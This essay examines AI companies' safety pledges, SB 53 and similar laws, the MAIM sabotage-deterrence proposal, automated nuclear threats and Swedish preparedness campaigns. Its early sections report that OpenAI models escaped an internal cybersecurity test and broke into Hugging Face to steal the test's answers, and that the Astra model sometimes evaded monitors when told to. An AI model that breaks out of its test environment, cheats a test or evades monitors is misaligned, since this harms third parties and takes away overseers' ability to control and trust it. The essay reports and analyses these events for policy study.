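The framework is stricter about the Critical level. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for such a model. It also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

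In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several outside specialists who thought the models had met the Critical definition. If they were right, OpenAI should have halted development at that point. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this. The Midas Project's founder pointed out that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the attack might not have involved the most serious kinds of flaw.

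OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Outsiders could not have discovered the test results themselves, and knew that Astra might be Critical because OpenAI told them within a day.

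OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other tasks involving Astra were waiting until they met new security requirements. Some Astra training and testing that already met the requirements continued. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

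Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. On a narrow reading, the duty to halt never applied, because OpenAI had set stricter security standards and put them into practice for the large run by the time it formally classified Astra as Critical. On a broader reading, the duty began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but the company only slowed development. The framework does not settle the question, because it requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical but does not clearly require a halt.

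OpenAI did less well on updating its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI's announcement two weeks later used the April 2025 definition of Critical and mentioned no new version. The framework had called the update an expectation, so missing it was not clearly a breach. But OpenAI had to decide how to treat its first Critical model under rules it had already said it would need to improve.

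The company also decided for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting restrictions, but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Given that evidence, a sceptical expert might have waited longer, but no outsider had the authority to make the company wait.

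OpenAI has continued to apply the framework. In November 2026, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company had released a second Critical model, this time only to a small group of vetted customers. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that OpenAI was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards.

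### Punishment by people who had not relied on the pledge

It is hard to tell how much the framework restrained OpenAI in August. The company said it slowed down because of the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra, and the break-in would have put any company under pressure to act, whatever it had promised.

The strongest official reaction did not depend on the framework. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. They also warned that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They did not mention the framework or the promise to halt in their letter.

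Voters angry at the loss of Latvia could punish their government without knowing that it had promised to defend the country. Similarly, officials can punish a company for breaking into someone else's computers without knowing that it had also promised to stop training dangerous models. The prospect of such punishment gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that people will notice, but much less reason to keep a promise when breaking it harms nobody at first.

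Even serious accidents can go unnoticed for a while. According to the letter, OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. A company could therefore break its pledge without realising it, which is one reason a framework needs good monitoring as well as honest managers.

### What the public knows

News coverage is a poor guide to how many people know about these pledges. A reader may see a headline about Anthropic's "safety promise" without learning what the promise was, and forget it by the following week. Polls showing that people worry about AI do not measure this awareness either, because someone can worry a great deal without having heard of any pledge.

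A useful poll would ask people what, if anything, a named company had promised to do if a model proved too dangerous. To detect guessing, it would include an invented pledge, as the British survey on NATO included a false statement about the United Nations. It would also need to be recent. Someone who said in March 2026 that Anthropic had promised to pause in all circumstances would have known more than most people but been out of date.

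### Whether companies keep their commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on testing, security and public trust. Researchers have tried to check on the public's behalf whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about each of 16 companies. A company scored a point on a question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the question described.

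The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study measures how much an interested outsider could verify, which in the model above affects s, the chance of detection. A company that scored zero may still have kept its word by protecting its model weights well but publishing nothing, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them.

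At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so, including all three Chinese ones. This breach is unusually easy to detect, since anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and the eight evidently did not think being caught would do them much harm.

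*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. It used 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, for a version it has since replaced. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards cannot fully explain the low scores.

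These scores measure what the frameworks promise, and a company could score well and then ignore its own rules. But vague promises also make breaches harder to identify. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Like the loopholes in alliance treaties, these phrases let a company continue training without breaking its pledge, and even people who knew the framework in detail could not tell whether the company had violated it.

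### How law can replace a missing public

A law can make officials, rather than the public, responsible for reading safety pledges, checking compliance and punishing breaches. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them from making misleading statements about whether they have followed the framework. The law protects employees who raise certain safety concerns, which matters because they are the most likely to know of a breach.

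Under SB 53, a voluntary pledge can become enforceable. The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was a possible first test of the law. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcement but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

The fines are small for companies of this size, at no more than $1 million per violation. If a pause would cost a company $100 million, skipping it would leave the company $99 million better off, even if the state were certain to impose the maximum fine for one violation. An official finding that the company had broken its word might cost it more than the fine, because customers, investors and journalists would no longer have to judge that for themselves.

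SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. The founder of the Midas Project said the law requires little more than that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Anthropic writes that it addresses some requirements of laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its well-known Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaching that policy would not necessarily breach the framework that California enforces.

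New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. In the European Union, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The office can then examine the framework even if voters never read it.

Even when a company publishes a promise to halt at a certain threshold, only someone with access to its test results can tell whether a model has crossed that threshold. Illinois' SB 315 addresses this problem by providing for audits. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its policy about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. An auditor with a legal right to the evidence could in principle examine both.

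The accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September 2026 also covers an external auditor, as well as internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But the accord is voluntary, so the government could not take a company to court for breaking it by dismissing its auditor or ignoring the findings. Any penalty would again depend on whether people heard about the breach and cared.

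### Pledges that cost something in advance

A company can also try to show it is serious by spending money before anyone has caught it doing wrong. In *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals to AI, using the same four categories as Quek. Two of these are tying hands, such as publicly promising to test models, and sunk costs, such as money already spent on testing facilities.

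One of the report's examples of a costly signal of restraint was Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product, which meant giving up the chance to be first. OpenAI compared poorly, although Toner was on its board at the time. The report is now mainly of historical interest as a judgement of the two companies, because it appeared more than two years before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and OpenAI had to deal with a Critical model.

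The categories still help assess what OpenAI did in 2026. Its promise to halt was hand-tying, while the two-week pause and the delayed training run were sunk costs. The new monitoring resembles an instalment cost, because OpenAI pays for as long as the monitoring continues. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

These sacrifices are better evidence than a promise alone, but OpenAI is the only source for the figure of 20 per cent. A sacrifice also shows that a company cares about safety only if a less careful company would not have made it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, even a company that cared little about safety might have paused for two weeks to placate regulators. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may be more informative, because OpenAI loses sales for as long as the delay lasts.

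Costly signals do not remove the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited in February. In the earlier example, the company gained 20 by breaking its pledge, but that gain might rise to 50 if a pause would let a rival overtake it. A penalty of 40 would then be too small to deter the company, even if everyone knew of the pledge and was certain to learn of the breach.

OpenAI has since called for shared rules that would reduce this pressure. Around the start of December 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that OpenAI wanted leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. If every serious competitor had to stop at the same point, a company would gain less by going ahead. If the gain fell back to 20 and the penalty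 stayed at 40, the company would again keep its pledge as long as the chance of detection was above one half.

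## Threats between states over advanced AI

A common stopping point of the kind OpenAI has called for would also have to bind developers in rival countries, whom American regulators cannot fine. One proposal is for governments to enforce it by threatening each other, as nuclear powers do. But much of such a threat would be secret, so hardly anyone at home could hold a leader to it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

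The best-known proposal for deterrence between states over advanced AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear power that attacks another can expect devastating retaliation.

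"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the danger that arises when one country comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival detects the project, fears that the lead will become permanent dominance, and threatens to sabotage it. The first country holds back because it expects to lose what it has built. If each country can threaten the other in this way, neither tries to build superintelligence.

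The proposal is partly a prediction about how states would behave. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence. A critic can accept the prediction and still doubt that the threats would produce restraint.

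The adversary's decision rule shows why restraint is hard to achieve. In the original example, an aggressor stood to gain 20 or lose 80, so a 0.2 chance of a fight was enough to deter it. A government seeking dominance through AI might stand to gain 80 if it succeeds and lose 20 if its project is wrecked. Deterring it would then take a chance of failure of 80/100, or 0.8.

Sabotage stops the project only if the other side detects the project in time, decides to act and succeeds. If the government running the project puts the chance of each step at 0.8, given that the previous step has happened, the chance of all three is 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is too low to deter it. Even if each chance is 0.9, the chance of all three is only 0.73. A more violent response would lower the probability needed to deter the government, because the government would lose more, but it would also be more dangerous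 for the side making the threat, so the threat would be harder to believe.

The threat of sabotage also cannot deter a government that expects its rival to win the race if it stops, and considers that outcome as bad as being sabotaged. Such a government has nothing to lose by trying. Restraint therefore has to be mutual. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes limits on a country's own AI development as part of the scheme, alongside the threats against its rival.

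### What the rival would have to know

To be deterred, a rival's leaders must know roughly where the red line is. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line, a nuclear attack, first among the reasons mutual assured destruction works. An attempt to dominate the world through AI has no such clear starting point. Suppose the red line were AI that does most of the research needed to build its successor. A company's AI might do 20 per cent of that work one year and 40 per cent the next, and two honest engineers could disagree about either figure.

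In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, without clearly disobeying at any point. An AI developer could approach a rival's red line in the same way, and the rival would have to decide which small step was worth a confrontation.

The leaders must also expect the other side to notice if they cross the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A spy might learn more, but even a company's own staff can take weeks to work out what a new model can do.

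Poor observation can also lead a government to sabotage the wrong project. Suppose one in ten foreign projects exceeds the limit, and an intelligence service flags 80 per cent of those that do and 20 per cent of those that don't. For every 100 projects, it would raise on average 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only about 31 per cent of its alarms would be right. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage projects that had stayed within the limit, which would give its rival little reason to comply.

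Finally, the leaders must believe that the other side can respond and would. MIRI doubts that the lines are clear or the threat credible, and particularly that sabotage could deny a rival progress. The rival could replace wrecked computers, and its researchers would still know what they had learned. If sabotage caused a delay of only a few months, a determined government might accept it. The threatening side could try to prove that sabotage would work by showing what it can do, but a demonstration may teach the rival how to protect itself.

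### The authors' remedies and the incentive to strike early

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognised that the arrangement would need care. They recommended clearly communicated escalation ladders, or sequences of increasingly severe responses, so that each side would know what to expect. They also recommended building AI facilities far from cities and being more transparent about data centres.

These measures answer some of the objections, but each has a drawback. An escalation ladder may stop a government from mistaking a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war, but it doesn't settle what should trigger the first response. Transparency makes cheating easier to detect, but it also shows a potential saboteur what to attack. An attack on remote facilities would kill fewer people, which makes the threat more believable but also more tempting to carry out.

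A government may also decide to act before its rival has crossed any line. Suppose that the rival's success would cost it 100, that sabotage would cost it 30 in retaliation and other harm, and that sabotage now has a 60 per cent chance of working. Let x be the chance that the rival will cross the line if nobody stops it. Acting now leads to an expected loss of

30 + 0.4 × 100x = 30 + 40x.

If sabotage would work just as well later, the government can wait and pay the 30 only if the rival crosses the line. Its expected loss is then 70x, which is never more than the loss from acting now. But if the rival is strengthening its defences and the chance of success will fall to 30 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is

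x(30 + 70) = 100x.

Acting now is better once x exceeds one half. A government could therefore attack a project that has broken no rule, only because it expects to be unable to stop it later. A rival that anticipates this would have reason to hide its project or rush to finish it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's essay appeared in September 2025, after the observability critique, and still presented deterrence as the best option. Their main argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the proposal created the danger, because states that fear for their survival may consider sabotage whatever strategists write. It is weaker against MIRI and Wildeford, who can agree that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other and still conclude that the result would be a series of attacks and failed threats.

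### A threat the public never hears

If one government privately warned another that it would sabotage a dangerous AI project, its own public could not punish it for failing to carry out a threat they did not know about. Voters would probably also not learn in time that the rival had crossed the line. An invasion of Latvia would be widely reported, but a rival might cross a line in AI development inside a guarded building, and both governments might prefer to keep it quiet.

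The government's own interests might be enough to make the threat credible. In the example above, if the government is certain that the rival will cross the line, sabotage reduces its expected loss from 100 to 70, including the loss of 30 from the sabotage itself, so it needs no pressure from voters. But if it puts the chance at only 30 per cent, sabotage still brings a loss of 30 and prevents an expected loss of only 18. A political penalty of more than 12 for doing nothing would make sabotage the better choice, but a public that doesn't know about the threat won't impose one. Domestic pressure would therefore be missing in the doubtful cases, where it could matter most.

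American law generally requires the president to report covert operations to the intelligence committees of Congress, so some members of Congress would know about them. Those members could press the president to act, but they could not easily alert the public because the information would be classified.

Announcing a threat to sabotage another state's AI project if it crossed a line would do little to make the threat more credible. A leader who backed down could always say that the project had not crossed the line, and voters would have no way to check. The leader could almost always claim that new information made it wiser to back down, an excuse that lowered the political penalty in Levendusky and Horowitz's experiment. Kurizaki's argument for private threats also seems to apply well here, since the threatened government can slow a secret project without its own public noticing.

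The public might matter more as a restraint on attacks. Voters who learned that their government had attacked a foreign data centre, and that retaliation had cut off their electricity, might ask why nobody had consulted them. In the target country, news of the attack could lead people to demand retaliation. Both governments would then have to deal with the public, which the original threat had been designed to avoid.

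### Handing the decision to a machine

A government could avoid relying on a domestic audience by programming a computer to carry out its threat. The leader in the earlier model weighs the losses from fighting against the penalty for backing down, but the computer would retaliate regardless of either. Like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, it can deter only if the adversary knows about it.

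In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Respondents in Britain read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second they also read that the system has been switched on.

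| Sample | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO strikes | Support for NATO strikes | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not significantly | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

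In the first study, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when he kept control. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it in each version, so automation was far from decisive. The second study removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Automation still affected the threat's credibility after this change.

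The result for members of Parliament is harder to interpret. Automation did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely, but it made them less willing to risk one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved. Or they may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented automated threat. In that case publicity would help the side making the threat by giving its opponent an excuse to back down, the opposite of the effect in Kurizaki's model. The sample was also small, and each MP read both versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them.

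These experiments asked people in the threatened country what they expected the threatening country to do, so they test the first premise of the awareness argument more directly than the experiments on audience costs. However, they removed one of the main difficulties by telling respondents that the intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real British government would have to judge whether the machine existed, whether it was on and whether someone in Moscow could secretly turn it off.

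The experiments also don't show that a leader would want such a machine. Reiter examines the idea in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), a chapter of *Untied Hands*. He grants that a computer would solve the credibility problem, since it is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". However, according to a note on the book from PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, he finds that states rarely let computers start wars. Perimeter fits this pattern because, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, it passes the final decision to an officer in a bunker.

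Leaders have good reason to be cautious about automatic launch systems. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning on. An automatic system might have treated the same signal as real. A system with a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰).

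Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own automated "dead hand" to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose adopting such systems and warn that an aggressor could use one to keep what it has conquered. Automation would suit threats to sabotage AI projects even less than it suits nuclear threats, because sensors can detect a missile launch or an explosion, with some errors, but not an attempt to gain world dominance.

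### What governments have said

The first talks about AI between the United States and China went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. But that November, President Biden and President Xi publicly agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that an American defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Britain and France have made similar commitments, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, but Russia has not.

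The talks resumed in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries with its ability to break into computer systems. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that Beijing kept the term "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

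On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. This is an open attempt to slow a rival's AI development that requires no threat of sabotage.

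Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) was more general, quoting Xi's call to ensure that AI always remains under human control. If both governments kept to Bessent's version, neither could hand a nuclear launch to a machine, but covert sabotage of a data centre may not count as a major military operation.

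None of these public statements names a level of AI capability that either country must not reach, or threatens sabotage if it does. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction therefore remains a proposal by private authors. If either government has made such a threat in secret, neither public can know.

Commentators have suggested details that the governments left out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger an alert. He says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. On nuclear weapons,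 the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticises governments for not agreeing on what human control means or how to enforce it, and proposes a formal, ideally binding, commitment.

An incident channel could still help governments distinguish deliberate sabotage from an accident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory's computers without its developer's knowledge, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, Beijing might think the United States had begun a campaign against its AI projects. A quick message explaining that the break-in was accidental could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Washington would have to share evidence, such as the agent's logs, to be believed, and it might hesitate to show a rival how its most capable models work.

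## What to tell the adversary, allies and the public

A government that stations troops abroad has to decide how much to say about them, to whom and when. Anything it tells its own voters also reaches the adversary. If Canada warns Moscow privately, for example, Canadians learn nothing from the warning. How much publicity a commitment needs therefore depends on what the government wants the publicity to achieve.

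### Deterrence, reassurance and consent

Deterring the adversary is the task that needs the least publicity at home. Moscow needs to know roughly what would trigger a response and who could carry it out, which it can learn from satellites and diplomats. Allies need more detail to be reassured, because they have to plan their own defence around the help they expect.

A government may also publicise a commitment so that its citizens can approve or reject it, and this reason holds even if the publicity makes nobody safer. Voters pay for the brigade, and some of their relatives would die in it if deterrence failed. Because voters did not know about Nixon's secret letters to South Vietnam, they could not approve or reject the commitment in them, which would have been objectionable even if the letters had deterred the North.

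Seeking public consent can weaken deterrence, because an informed public may decide that it does not want to fight for Latvia, and Moscow would notice. A government could avoid that debate by saying little, but it would then enter a crisis without knowing whether voters supported its promise. Consent doesn't require most people to remember the details. Parliament can agree on their behalf, provided that ministers tell it the truth and anyone can find out what it agreed to.

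### How threats can provoke

A threat or a show of force can make its target more determined to resist. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) tested this on 1,761 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk in February 2016. Everyone read about a dispute between the United States and China over military flights in the East China Sea. Of those who read nothing more, 40 per cent would use force to back the American claim, compared with 64 per cent of those who also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. The second group also accepted more economic damage, more military deaths and a higher risk of war.

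An attack might have this effect because it shows that China is more hostile than people had thought. To test this, the researchers told two other groups about dangerous flying by a Chinese pilot. One group was told that the Chinese and American planes narrowly missed each other, and the other that they collided and the American pilot died. The two groups judged China's strength and intentions similarly, but support for force was 46 per cent after the near miss and 58 per cent after the collision. A pilot's death in a storm had no significant effect, so people were not reacting to the loss alone. Dafoe and colleagues think that honour, revenge and reputation explain the difference.

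The experiment tested the effect of harm, not of announcements alone. The evidence that publicity matters comes from the researchers' review of historical cases, in which incidents seemed more provocative when they were explicit, public and disrespectful, and when nobody apologised. In the XYZ affair of the 1790s, for example, Americans were furious that French agents had demanded bribes from their diplomats, although nobody had been hurt. Such cases are easy to find because they ended in uproar, so they cannot show how often public threats cause none.

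A promise to defend Latvia requires Russia only to stay where it is, which gives it less reason to feel humiliated than a demand to withdraw would. A government that has to make a demand can make it privately.

### The commitment trap

A public threat can also make it harder for a government to back down. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, examined the American policy of hinting at nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. He argued that such hints increase the damage to the president's reputation if an attack comes and he does nothing. The threat becomes more credible because he is more likely to carry it out, including in cases where he would otherwise have chosen not to. Sagan calls this the commitment trap. He argued that the hints should not change an adversary's view of American interests or of the damage America might suffer in return,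 because the adversary can estimate these in advance and knows that leaders exaggerate.

Suppose that without a nuclear threat, the chance of a chemical attack is 10 per cent and the chance that the president would respond to one with nuclear weapons is 5 per cent. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 per cent. If a threat cuts the chance of an attack to 4 per cent but raises the chance of nuclear retaliation to 50 per cent, the chance of nuclear use is 2 per cent, four times as high as without the threat.

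Sagan's main example is Kennedy, who felt bound by his warnings about Cuba. Kennedy nevertheless made a more explicit threat on 22 October 1962, saying that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. If a Soviet officer had fired a missile without orders, Kennedy would have had to start a nuclear war or break his word.

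However, Sagan's account of the 1991 Gulf War suggests that a leader can escape the trap. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that he would pay a "terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, for terrorism or for destroying Kuwait's oil installations. Iraq did not use those weapons, but it ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields. Bush did not use nuclear weapons, which he had privately ruled out, or remove Saddam from power. The vague wording let Bush choose his response, but it also left Saddam to guess which of the three warnings was most serious.

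Iraqi officials later said that fear of nuclear retaliation had stopped them from using chemical weapons. Sagan doubts them, partly because the story cast Iraq as a victim. He also notes that Bush and his colleagues wrote in their memoirs that they had never planned such retaliation. A future president who wants an adversary to believe a nuclear threat may therefore have to make it more explicit, which would make it harder to back away from if deterrence failed. Sagan recommends threatening a devastating conventional response instead. His argument suggests that governments should threaten only what they would still be willing to do if the threat failed.

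### The vulnerability of visible forces

Stijnman (2026), a serving Dutch officer, argues in *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* that NATO's forces in the Baltic states are so easy to find that Russia might be tempted to strike them first. Stijnman writes that drones and networked sensors have cut the time between detecting a target and hitting it from days to minutes. In the 2025 exercise Hedgehog, British and Estonian units moved and parked their vehicles as if nobody could see them, and a small team of drone operators put two battalions out of action. The Baltic states also have little room for retreat, and a heavy division normally needs 50 to 100 kilometres of depth to absorb an attack and counterattack.

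He warns that a Russian government already considering war might think it could destroy the visible brigades and take what it wanted before reinforcements arrived. He advises NATO to disperse its forces and conceal their location, composition and readiness, while keeping a limited visible presence. He advises against relying mainly on unmanned systems at the front, because Russia might then expect to seize territory without killing any allied soldiers. He also wants close contact between NATO and Russian officers, since concealment makes misunderstandings more likely.

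This is a good argument for keeping military details secret, but it gives only weak support for keeping voters uninformed. The vulnerability Stijnman describes comes largely from radio signals, satellite photographs and fixed barracks. He also includes official announcements among the sources of information, but a minister gives Russia no new target by telling Canadians that about 2,000 of their soldiers are in Latvia and would fight. She should not say where the soldiers would disperse or which roads their ammunition would use, and voters do not need these details to judge the policy.

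### What silence can cost

A government that says too little may leave the adversary with the wrong impression, as Britain did before the Falklands invasion. At home, people who learn of a deployment from its first casualties may ask why the soldiers were there, as American senators did after the deaths in Niger.

A secret promise is also easy to abandon. If only the leader and an ally know of it, the leader's successor can drop it without having to explain the decision at home. The ally can publish the text, but this may come too late to matter, as it did with Nixon's letters to South Vietnam. Giving a parliamentary committee a copy would be more useful, because its members could object before the government acted.

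### How much an information campaign can teach

In late 2024, Sweden sent every household a booklet on what to do if crisis or war comes. The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) measured the campaign's effect in *Undersökning visar* (2025), which compares answers from September 2024 with those of about 2,000 people questioned that winter, after the booklet had gone out.

| Share of respondents who | Before | After |
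|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they knew the state of Sweden's preparedness | 30% | 38% |
| Agreed that the duty to help defend the country applies from age 16 to 70 | 42% | 49% |
| Knew where to get information on preparing for crisis or war | 58% | 68% |

Only 64 per cent of respondents had looked at the contents. If all the improvement came from these readers, they gained about 11 to 16 percentage points (7/0.64 to 10/0.64). These are modest effects for a booklet sent to the whole country. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from the news. People who join web panels may also be unusually well informed. About half the respondents still did not recognise a legal duty that applies to most adults in Sweden. A leaflet about soldiers in another country would probably teach people less.

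There is little evidence on how long people remember. A year after an earlier booklet came out in 2018, MSB (2019) found that 63 per cent said it had made them think more about how they would cope in a crisis, but this did not test what they knew. Brommesson and Bengtsson (2019), in *Staten som kommunikatör*, questioned a panel just before the 2018 campaign and again two weeks after it. By then, people thought citizens and others had more responsibility for preparedness, but their trust in the authorities had not changed significantly.

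Campaigns can also worry people. In MSB's later survey, 39 per cent said that the new booklet had made them worried, compared with 24 per cent in 2018, although the agency thinks the worsening security situation explains much of the difference. News coverage can have similar effects. MSB's *Undersökning om allmänhetens reaktioner efter skarpa krigsuttalanden* (2024) reported that 38 per cent felt more worried after prominent warnings in January 2024 that war could come to Sweden, and that one in three had begun to think more about preparing at home. *Medborgarengagemang i hemberedskap i kampanj- och kristider* (2024) reports that the people who engage most are often those already best able to cope.

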